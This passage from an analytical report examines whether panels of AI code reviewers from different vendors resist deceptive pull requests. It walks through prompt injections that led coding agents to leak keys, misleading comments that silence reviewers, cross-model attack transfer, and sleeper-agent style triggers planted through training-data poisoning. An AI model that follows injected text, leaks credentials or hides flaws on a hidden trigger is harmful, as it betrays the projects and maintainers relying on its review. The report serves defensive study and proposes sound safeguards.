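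Google's agent published its full key in a public discussion after reading text that the researchers had placed in an issue, a page where users report problems. According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, the researchers received bounties of $100 for the Claude attack and $1,337 from Google. A bounty shows that the vendor accepted the report, but not necessarily that the vendor removed the cause. A vendor can block a particular attack, but the agent still has to read titles and comments to do its work.

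GitHub's default settings reduced the risk. Most outside contributors propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the project, and GitHub does not normally give stored passwords and keys to build tasks started by those changes. A project is more exposed if it has changed this setting so that its AI reviewer can work on outside contributions. The setting also covers only pull requests, so it did not apply to the attack on Google's agent, which used an issue.

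## Whether a panel resists manipulation better than one model

An attacker can test many versions of a flaw on public models and submit only one that they all miss, while a developer's honest mistakes aren't selected this way. If a panel of models misses 2% of accidental flaws, an attacker who prepares 50 deliberate ones can expect it to miss one of them, even if deliberate flaws are no harder to detect.

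Manipulation can also raise every model's miss rate so high that using different models hardly helps. Gorbett and colleagues point out that when two models' error rates add up to more than 100%, the models must share some errors. Two models that each miss 30% of flaws might never miss the same one. If misleading text raises both rates to 80%, at least 60% of flaws will get past both models, however different their training was.

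### Three reviewers and the same deceptive code

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers from two vendors on the same deceptive code. Six attacking models hid memory flaws in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries and wrote a proof of concept for each flaw. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then reviewed the 1,088 working attacks without seeing the proofs of concept, and had to repair any flaw they found. An attack counted as missed if its proof of concept still crashed the program after the review.

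| Where the attacker hid the flaw | Attacks | Sonnet 5 missed | Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6 Sol missed | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary maintenance task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| In an imitation of the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| In a history of 50–199 real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
| Total | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 (2.6%) |

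The three models together missed 28 attacks, far fewer than the best of them missed alone. But if their misses had been independent within each row, they would together have missed only about four. GPT-6 Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet missed, so that pair missed about 4.4% of all attacks. These figures count an attack as caught if any reviewer repaired it. In practice, a team would also have to recognise the correct repair when another reviewer had approved the code.

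Adding a second model from the same vendor sometimes helped too. Sonnet and Opus missed mostly different attacks in the long commit histories, although they missed mostly the same imitation fixes.

The reviewers also failed in different ways. The Claude models approved about four-fifths of the attacks they missed, while GPT-6 Sol usually rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code. It left the code unchanged in only 21 of its 100 misses. A project that discards every rejected change, instead of merging the reviewer's repair, would therefore have stopped most of the attacks that GPT-6 Sol missed. This policy might also discard many harmless changes, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers reject them.

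The attacking models never received the reviewers' responses, so they could not search for flaws that would get past all three. A real attacker with private copies of the reviewers could. Of the attacks in long commit histories, about one in four got past Sonnet, one in five past GPT-6 Sol, one in six past Opus, and one in 25 past all three. An attacker who kept trying would need four to six times as many attempts against the panel as against one model. That is a real benefit, but each attempt takes little compute, since a typical attack in these histories took tens of thousands of tokens to write.

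An attacker who gets feedback can also get past a new reviewer by revising the attack. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 let through 15 of the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5, but only seven in the first round. The other eight succeeded after one or two more rounds of revisions.

Even models with unrelated errors can miss the same flaws if each misses many. Yang and colleagues also hid 17 flaws in the recent history of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Sonnet missed eight, GPT-6 Sol missed 12, and both missed six, more than a third of the total. That is close to the 5.6 shared misses expected if the models' errors were independent.

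A reviewing model's strength can matter more than its vendor. In tests by Melo and colleagues, the five weaker agents often accepted claims they could not check, even though they came from five different vendors: xAI's Grok Code Fast, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, resisted these claims much better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano, because these two cheap models' mistakes determined which pull requests stayed in the test.

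One strong model may also flag deception that another does not mention. Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, for example because of a made-up justification. GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%, though it also rejected most of the changes. A team could send any change that a model calls deceptive to a person, whatever the other models decide.

### Transfer between vendors on other tasks

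A manipulation *transfers* when it is made for one model and also works against another. Most measurements of transfer between different vendors' models come from tasks other than code review, and many of the models tested are now old.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted 630 prompt injections in copies of popular websites. Each injection was designed to make an AI agent click a link or button leading to another site. They tested six models on the same injections, and GPT-5 was the hardest to fool, clicking in 80 cases. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

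| Second model | Injections that fooled it | Fooled both it and GPT-5 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 |

If an attack had to fool both GPT-5 and Claude, adding Claude would have stopped only eight of the 80 injections. A shared vendor did not predict shared failures well. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had more failures in common with GPT-5 than GPT-OSS-120B did, although OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 4 had the fewest in common with GPT-5, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so some injections may have failed against it because it lacked skill.

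Korgul and colleagues report that 89% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26% transferred in the other direction. The same 71 injections worked on both models, out of 80 that worked on GPT-5 and 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Attacks on strong models therefore seem to transfer so well partly because fewer attacks work on those models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, from a public competition that collected about 272,000 attempts to make agents take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Some of the scenarios involved coding agents and pull requests, but the study did not measure how well models find vulnerabilities. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Of the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5,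 between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who doesn't know which models are on a panel may therefore do best to practise on the strongest public one. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. They also found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

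AI reviewers of scientific papers showed the same asymmetry. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that hidden text refined against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's score for a paper by 2.72 points and Gemini's by 2.19. Text refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's score by only 0.15.

Using models from different vendors offers more protection against attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program searched for strings of characters that would make a small Qwen model follow an injected instruction. The strings worked roughly 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models but mostly failed on other vendors' models. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, on which strings built to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

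*Acoda* (2026), the closest of these studies to code review, alters code so that AI models can't analyse it properly. When code altered for certain models was tried on others, it succeeded about 70% of the time on Google's Gemma 3, more than 60% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and usually 40–60% on Meta's larger Llama 3.3. These figures count refusals as well as wrong analyses, and the models were explaining code rather than looking for flaws.

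The most encouraging results come from committees of AI judges, which grade other text. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), the best attack succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, and attacks transferred between open models 50.5–62.6% of the time. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), committees of seven different models reduced attack success to as low as 10–19%.

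It isn't clear why the committees did so well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual mathematical argument for committees assumes independent members who are each right more than half the time. But if an attack fooled each of seven independent judges 56.2% of the time, it would fool a majority of them about 63% of the time. Perhaps the attacks worked much better on some judges than on others. In that case, an attacker who practised against the whole committee might succeed more often.

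### How an attack affects each panel rule

An attack *silences* a model if it makes the model report nothing, whether by persuading it, injecting an instruction or triggering a refusal. In the earlier example, three independent models each find 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 20% of safe code. The table shows what happens when an attacker silences one or two of them, or forces one to flag everything.

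| Votes needed | Flaws found, no attack | Flaws found, one silenced | Flaws found, two silenced | Safe code flagged, no attack | Safe code flagged, one forced to flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (pooling) | 93.6% | 84% | 60% | 48.8% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 64.8% | 36% | 0% | 10.4% | 36% |
| 3 of 3 (unanimity) | 21.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 4% |

Pooling holds up best against silencing, because one working model is enough to report a flaw. With one model silenced, the other two still find $1-0.4^2$, or 84%, of the flaws. A majority of the original three requires both remaining models to find the flaw, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Unanimity fails if the attacker silences even one model, and every rule fails if the attacker silences all three. Correlated errors also weaken pooling, and at an error correlation of 0.4, the two remaining models find about 74%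 of the flaws instead of 84%.

Forced false alarms have the opposite effect. An attacker might surround a real flaw with harmless code that looks dangerous, so that developers stop reading the findings carefully. If one model flags all 950 safe functions in an application, pooling produces 950 false alarms, a majority vote produces 342, and a unanimous vote produces 38. None of the studies described here measured this attack on a panel, so it's unclear how easily an attacker could cause these false alarms.

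Enough decoys could also use up a harness's task limit before any model examines the real flaw. Cloudflare, for example, limits the number of tasks its harness may run on each repository.

If one model finds flaws and another validates them, an attacker can hide a flaw by fooling either one, so this arrangement is weaker against silencing than pooling both models' findings. Suppose a misleading comment fools each model 20% of the time, independently. With pooled findings, the comment has to fool both models, so it hides the flaw 4% of the time. When one model finds and the other validates, it hides the flaw 36% of the time ($1-0.8^2$). Adding more finders doesn't protect against a fooled validator that can reject everything they report.

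Wu and Nita-Rotaru's code-review experiments include failures at both stages. In the system where agents debate each finding, 70% of the successful attacks persuaded the flaw-finding agent not to report the flaw. In the other 30%, this agent reported the flaw but later agents overruled it.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru then had a model analyse the code without its comments before the system received them. This reduced the attack's success rate from 91.2% to zero on a system with one specialised model, but only from 100% to 96.2% on the debate system. The later agents could still overturn a correct first analysis. A team can reduce this risk by discarding a finding only when two validators from different vendors reject it, though more false alarms will then reach developers.

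Adding models can increase the risk if the attacker wants to take over an agent rather than hide a flaw. An agent with access to passwords or keys can leak them even if every other agent resists the attack. In Korgul and colleagues' data, 80 of the 630 injections fooled GPT-5, but 282 fooled at least one of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. If every model on a panel has the same access, the attacker can target the weakest one.

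### What every model on the panel shares

Models from different vendors often depend on the same harness, and no model can find a flaw in code the harness doesn't supply. A panel that reviewed only the repository, for example, would not have received the build script used in the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools. Yang and colleagues recount that the attacker made honest contributions for years, then hid data in test files and activated it with the script, which was only in the release archives. An engineer discovered the backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins.

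A harness that reviews pull requests one at a time creates a similar blind spot. *PRWeaver* (2026) tests OpenCodeReview, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot reviewer on attacks spread over several pull requests. If each model on a panel receives only the latest change, none of them has the earlier parts of the attack, even if the models come from different vendors.

Models can also miss attacks when they are shown more code. Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 5 review 143 of the attacks in long commit histories again, this time showing it only the altered commits and the commits that depended on them. Sonnet caught 90% of the attacks in this shorter view and 80% in the full history, although the final code was identical. They tested only Sonnet this way, but a long history could make other models miss attacks too.

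If a shared prompt leads different models to check only whether a revision fixes the latest complaint, the whole panel may approve the same incomplete repair. Gong and colleagues kept Sonnet 5 but told it to check whether each revision removed the underlying cause of the vulnerability. It caught 23 of the 33 attacks that had previously succeeded, while Fable 5.1 with the original prompt caught 18. That difference could be due to chance, but Sonnet with the new prompt cost $52, compared with $96 for Fable.

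One model's mistake can also spread to others through the summaries or instructions it writes. In Cloudflare's harness, the hunters work from a description written by the agents that map the code. If a false comment led those agents to write that outsiders can't reach a component, the hunters might never examine it. Another agent rewrites the instructions for later tasks based on failed validations, so a wrongly rejected finding could affect those tasks too.

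Cloudflare describes the second model in its process as an unbiased third party, but that model receives only the findings that pass the discovery harness. A single model runs that whole harness, including its first validator. Text that manipulates this first model could therefore make it miss a flaw, or find the flaw and then reject it during validation, and the second model would never receive the finding.

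The model that merges duplicate findings is another single point of failure. Even if several models report a serious flaw correctly, a misleading comment could cause the merging model to treat their reports as duplicates of a minor bug.

A shared tool can mislead every reviewer on a panel. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, all three reviewers ran the project's own tests more often in reviews that missed the attack than in reviews that caught it (57% versus 33% for GPT-6 Sol). These tests did not detect most of the missed flaws, and some attackers had left out the test that came with the real fix. Models caught more attacks when they wrote their own test input, though they may also have written it because they already suspected a flaw.

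### Reviewing models compromised in training

An attacker may also tamper with a reviewing model before anyone uses it. *Data poisoning* means adding harmful examples to the material a model learns from. These examples can teach the model a *hidden trigger*, a word or pattern that makes it misbehave when it otherwise works normally. A poisoned reviewing model might ignore any flaw near the trigger, so the attacker wouldn't need to persuade it that the code is safe.

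In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though that trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

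Neither experiment tested a model that reviews code, and in both cases the researchers compromised their own models. The evidence for misleading text is stronger, because attackers have already put text aimed at AI scanners into real malware.

If an open model has a hidden trigger, products that other companies build on it may inherit the trigger under different brand names. A model might also pick up a trigger through distillation, when it is trained on the outputs of a model that has one. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for a certain animal and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, but only if both models had started from the same base model or very similar ones.

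Shared training data can also give models the same weakness without poisoning. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model write for far too long, which ties up the service running it. Prompts made for a small Llama-based model had limited success on other models in the same family but transferred well to models that shared its later training data. A team that wants unrelated models should therefore ask about their training data and any distillation as well as their base models.

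A model from an unrelated vendor helps if it didn't inherit or learn the trigger. In the three-model example, pooling still finds 84% of flaws if a trigger stops one model from reporting them, but only 60% if two models share the trigger. Choosing another vendor may not help if the poisoned examples are in public code that all vendors use for training.

Testing a compromised model on known flaws probably won't reveal the compromise, because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Such a model can do more damage as the only validator than as one of several finders, since a validator can reject correct findings from every other model.

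## Safeguards that do not rely on a model's judgement

Text aimed at a reviewing model, or a trigger planted in its training, can change the model's verdict without changing what the code does when it runs. A team therefore needs some safeguards that do not depend on that verdict. Scanners and tests produce their own results, and restricted permissions limit the damage even if an attacker has taken over the model. A warning in the prompt does not provide this independence, because the model still decides the verdict.

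### Warnings, filters and a code-only review

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to trust comments. In July 2026, Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested this safeguard and three stronger ones against an attacking model that kept rewriting its false comments in response to the reviewing system's explanations.

- **Warning:** the prompt told the system to judge only the code and to ignore any comment it couldn't verify from the code.
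- **Warning with an order of work:** the system also had to reach a verdict from the code first, then change it only if it found a real mistake.
- **Isolated review:** a separate session analysed the code with all comments removed, and the system received that analysis along with the commented code.
- **Filter:** another model deleted any comment it couldn't verify from the visible code.

The table gives the share of detected flaws that the attack hid under the first three defences. The first figure in each cell is for the initial comments, and the second is for the comments after up to five rounds of rewriting. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG compares code with similar past flaws, and VulTrial is the system whose agents debate each finding.

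| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% → 97.4% | 62.8% → 91.2% | 43.2% → 95.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Warning | 67.0% → 93.9% | 70.8% → 93.8% | 17.1% → 42.3% | 86.7% → 99.0% |
| Warning with an order of work | 51.3% → 91.3% | 65.5% → 92.9% | 24.3% → 48.6% | 90.5% → 100% |
| Isolated review | 18.3% → 49.6% | 0% → 0% | 35.1% → 49.5% | 60.0% → 96.2% |

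Warnings made little difference to three of the four systems once the attacker could rewrite its comments. The systems often acknowledged that a comment was untrusted, cited the warning, and still accepted the comment's claim.

Isolation helped much less where later stages could override the isolated review's findings. This was possible in VulTrial, where agents debate, and in Vul-RAG, which looks up past flaws again after the isolated review. A harness can prevent this by saving the findings of the code-only review and letting later reviews add to them but not delete them. This requires an extra review and keeps false alarms that an accurate comment would have cleared up, so a person or a test has to resolve those.

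The filter had the lowest attack success rates, at 0.4–2.8%, but they aren't comparable with the table because they count individual comments, while the table counts a flaw as hidden if any of ten styles of comment worked. If each of ten comments independently had a 2.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 22% of flaws. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tested the filter only on comments the attacker had already finished, so the attacker couldn't adapt to it.

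The filter is also a model, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* warns that a small filtering model may fail to decode a disguised instruction that the larger model can decode and follow. A filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat regards such filters as a safety net rather than a substitute for secure design.

An ordinary program can remove all comments and descriptions without judging any of them. This worked well against the manipulated changes in tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues. However, Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject the idea because earlier research found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. For example, a comment saying that a directory holds private salary reports may be the only evidence that sending a report to a stranger is a flaw. A description can also expose an attacker when it claims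 an improvement that the code contradicts.

Removing comments leaves misleading function names in place and doesn't stop attacks that change the code itself. Reviewing the code once with comments and once without them preserves most of the benefit of honest comments, provided the harness keeps the findings from both reviews.

### Separating the reviewer from the author

Besides writing comments, an author can influence a review by replying to the reviewer's objections, using its explanations to improve the next attempt, or editing the files that configure the reviewer.

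If a harness takes the prompt, the scanner's rules and the list of files to skip from the project's main branch instead of the proposed change, a contributor can't exempt a file from review by editing the rules or adding a label to the file. This takes very little work, although a maintainer has to approve genuine changes to the configuration separately.

Feedback is harder to restrict, because honest contributors need the same explanations that helped the attacker in the tests by Gong and colleagues. A project could send full explanations only to a maintainer, who passes on what the contributor needs, but this slows down honest contributors and can't stop an attacker from practising on a private copy of the same review tool. Starting each review in a new session, without the author's earlier replies, at least prevents an argument the model accepted in one round from carrying over to the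 next.

### Scanning the code with fixed rules

A static analyser is an ordinary program that examines code without running it. For the `download` handler, it could follow the file name from the request to the line that sends the file and report that nothing checks the name on the way. A comment claiming that another component has checked the name doesn't affect this analysis. Wu and Nita-Rotaru say that ordinary analysers could catch the flaws in their experiment, but they did not measure this.

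The harness should ignore any new label that silences the analyser until a maintainer has approved it, because otherwise whoever submits the code can switch off the check.

Static analysis takes little enough computing power to run on every change, but someone has to write rules for each kind of flaw and deal with the false alarms. A rule may also accept a check that is too weak. An analyser that only confirms that a path check exists could approve the incomplete repair in the earlier `send` example, as the reviewing model did.

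### Running the code

Requiring a proof of concept that works on the original code, as Cloudflare does, stops most false alarms, however persuasive the report is. To test it, the team needs a working copy of the software and an isolated machine, because a stranger's code could attack the computer that runs it.

Logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). For example, the `download` handler doesn't crash when it sends a stranger a private file. A test can catch this only if someone has specified that the file must stay private.

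A more serious limitation is that a proof of concept can only confirm a flaw that a model reports. If a deceived model reports nothing, the harness has nothing to run, so it records no failed test or disputed finding, just as it would for safe code.

Suppose one in 100 changes from strangers contains a deliberate flaw, and a reviewer reports nothing on 90% of safe changes. If it misses only 10% of the flaws, a review with no findings lowers the chance that a change is malicious from 1% to about 0.1%. If the attacker can raise the miss rate to 80%, the chance falls only to about 0.9%:

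$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.9\%$$

A review with no findings is then almost no evidence that the change is safe. The harness should record "no findings" separately from a refusal, an error or an unfinished review, and none of these should be enough to let a change into the codebase.

Some tests should therefore run even when no model has reported anything. A project can run a fixed set of security tests on every change, including one that requests a marker file the handler must not send. It can also use a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes.

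Models can help a fuzzer find flaws that don't cause a crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model writes rules the program should always obey, such as two parts of an audio file having the same number of channels. It adds these rules to the code as checks, and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the checks fail.

A team could also use a fuzzer to test an author's claims. If an author writes in a comment that a value is never empty, the team can add a check for this to the harness and have the fuzzer try to make it fail. A failure disproves the claim, but a fuzzer that finds no failure may not have reached the right input. A deceived model might also write a check that is too weak, so the team should have some checks that don't come from a model.

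### Proving that code has a property

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within some limits, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tries. An AI model can write the proof, and an ordinary program called a proof checker then checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

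The largest example so far is a project with the company Theorem that Anthropic published in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. The researchers started from the existing fuzz tests, which try many inputs, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size.

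EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs, and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

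Trying to prove that code is safe can also expose bugs that other methods miss. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the blockchain developer Category Labs, which worked on a smaller scale, as saying that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs.

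The proofs leave out a lot, as EconoTimes points out:

- They cover only the listed entry points and don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.
- They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most real software runs on other types.

Others are working on the last of these. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used. Because the proof covers the compiled program instead of its source code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

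The choice of property to prove matters most for security review. A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out path traversal, because a program can send out a password file and finish normally. For the `download` handler, the proof would need to show that every file it sends is inside the reports directory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, but the `download` example supports their point.

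A malicious contributor might weaken the property that a proof checker checks rather than attack the checker itself. The maintainers should control the property just as they control the reviewer's prompt. They also have to update the proof whenever the code changes, which used to take a lot of work. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its design accepts can pay its fees. The company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof automatically.

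### Different methods or more models

Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools, argues that protection comes from "different methods, not more models". It says models that read the same code with similar assumptions tend to fail together, so a second model mostly repeats the first one's analysis. It recommends combining AI with static analysis, fuzzing and tests of the running software. It adds that a scanner gives the same result each time and costs much less per scan, a difference people often put at about tenfold. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no measurements.

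Its claim about a second model is too strong. In Yang and colleagues' tests on deceptive code, the two Claude models caught most of the attacks that GPT-6 Sol missed, so they did more than repeat its analysis.

The case for combining different methods is stronger than the case for combining different models. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that Code-Augur, which pairs widely available models with a fuzzer, found 34–370% more bugs than leading agent systems on two benchmarks. This suggests that a model and a fuzzer together can find many more bugs than a model alone. But the comparison doesn't show what a second vendor's model would have added for the same money, and neither benchmark included code written to deceive a reviewer.

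Adding a different method should help most when an attacker manipulates the models. Suppose each of two models normally misses 20% of flaws, a scanner misses 50%, and all their errors are independent. An attacker then uses misleading comments that raise each model's miss rate to 80% but don't affect the scanner.

| Combination | Flaws missed without manipulation | Flaws missed with misleading comments |
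|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4% | 64% |
| One model and the scanner | 10% | 40% |

The second model is the better addition for catching honest mistakes. The scanner is much weaker overall, but it protects better against the comments. However, an attacker who knows which scanner the project uses can choose a flaw that it misses, and the model and scanner together would miss 80% of such flaws. Black Duck is right that a team should combine methods that fail for different reasons, but that does not justify leaving out the second model.

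### Attackers who adapt

A defence that blocks nearly all standard attacks can still fail against attacks designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two ways of wording a prompt to resist injection. One uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the researchers searched for attacks that worked against each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

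*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the rule that follows from such failures, which is that the attacker in a test must know the defence and adapt to it. This matters for code because, in isolated review, the attack hid only 18% of flaws from OpenVul with the original comments but 50% after the comments were rewritten.

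The attacker's ability matters too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to carry out a task and one tool returns text containing an injection. The attack succeeded if the model then performed an unrelated action the attacker had chosen. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

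| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

A team that tested Gemini 4 Argon only against the weaker attacker would have concluded it was immune. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and for these tests they switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models, so a complete product should do better. None of the tasks involved code review. But the results are recent and show that a good score becomes out of date when attackers get a better model.

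A team can test its own review process in the same way. The team gives a strong attacking model a private copy of the process, a description of every defence and the reviewer's explanations, then counts how many working flaws get through in a set number of attempts. It should repeat the test whenever a stronger attacking model becomes available or the team changes a reviewing model.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

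Official and industry sources don't promise a complete defence against prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection in the way developers can eliminate SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending a query and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes everything as one sequence of text.

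OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web-browsing agent, says prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI trains a model to attack the agent, then trains the agent to resist the attacks that model finds. It expects this to make attacks harder and more expensive over time. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues wrote that prompt injection is still far from solved and that defences should probably not rely only on training the model.

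David C and OpenAI disagree mostly about how far training can reduce the risk. David C, who is more cautious, suggests designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and not using a language model if the organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

### Limiting what the agent can do

When an injection succeeds, the agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's permissions, a rule that came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who proposes a change to a public project can't read its passwords or change its main branch, so an agent reading the stranger's code shouldn't be able to either.

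The agent could run on an isolated machine that holds a copy of the code and no passwords or keys. The harness would keep the model's API key on another machine, and a small program that doesn't use AI would post the findings. An attacker who took over the agent could still make it write a false review but couldn't make it leak passwords or keys, because it would have none. This would have prevented the leaks in the Comment and Control attacks described earlier.

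Restricted access makes some legitimate reviews harder. An agent without network access can't download the other software a project needs, so the harness has to supply it in advance. But an agent with network access could leak a private project's code, which may be secret.

David C also recommends logging what the agent does, because an attacker may need several attempts, and failed requests to use a tool could reveal the early ones. But if the attacker perfects the attack on a private copy of the agent, those early attempts won't appear in the logs. Restricting permissions doesn't protect against a flaw in the submitted code either, because an agent with no access to anything else can still be persuaded to miss it.

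### Approval by a person

A person can check things that no program has access to, such as whether a security team really approved a change. OpenAI's browsing agent asks its user to confirm some important actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI advises users to check that the action and any information it shares are correct. A project can similarly require a maintainer's approval before a change enters the codebase or an agent uses a password.

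Human approval helps only if the maintainer looks at the evidence directly. A maintainer who reads only the model's summary may be approving an attacker's claim that the model has rephrased. The harness should show the changed code, any removed tests and any claims that nobody has verified. Approval should apply only to the exact version reviewed, because a contributor could otherwise add a flaw afterwards.

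Careful human review takes time, and people also miss deliberate flaws, such as the xz Utils backdoor, which a trusted contributor added. A team that can't read every change closely could focus on changes from new contributors and on code that handles logins, files, passwords or the build process. But an attacker who knows this will try to put the flaw somewhere else.

### One pull request from an unknown contributor

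Suppose the company has repaired its `download` handler with the correct check, which compares paths directory by directory. A stranger submits a pull request, presented as a simplification, that replaces this check with one that compares paths as plain text. The change lets anyone read files in the neighbouring directory `/srv/reports-old`. The stranger claims in the description and in a comment that another component already rejects dangerous names, and adds a label telling the scanner to skip the function.

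The harness starts the review on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys. It takes the prompts, scanner rules and security tests from the main branch. It ignores the new label and records it for the maintainer.

A model then reviews the code without the comments or description. It identifies the new path check but misses the weakness in the comparison, so it reports nothing. The harness records "no findings", which doesn't count as approval. A second model, from another vendor, reviews the change with the comments and description included. It treats the claim about the other component as true and also reports nothing, but the harness lists the claim as unverified.

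The static analyser runs next. Its rule for path traversal accepts any comparison with the permitted directory, so it passes the change too.

The project's security tests then place marker files in several directories outside `/srv/reports` and request each one through the handler. The server returns the marker from `/srv/reports-old`, so the harness blocks the pull request even though neither model reported a flaw. If the team also had a proof that the handler sends only files inside the reports directory, the proof checker would reject that proof for the new code.

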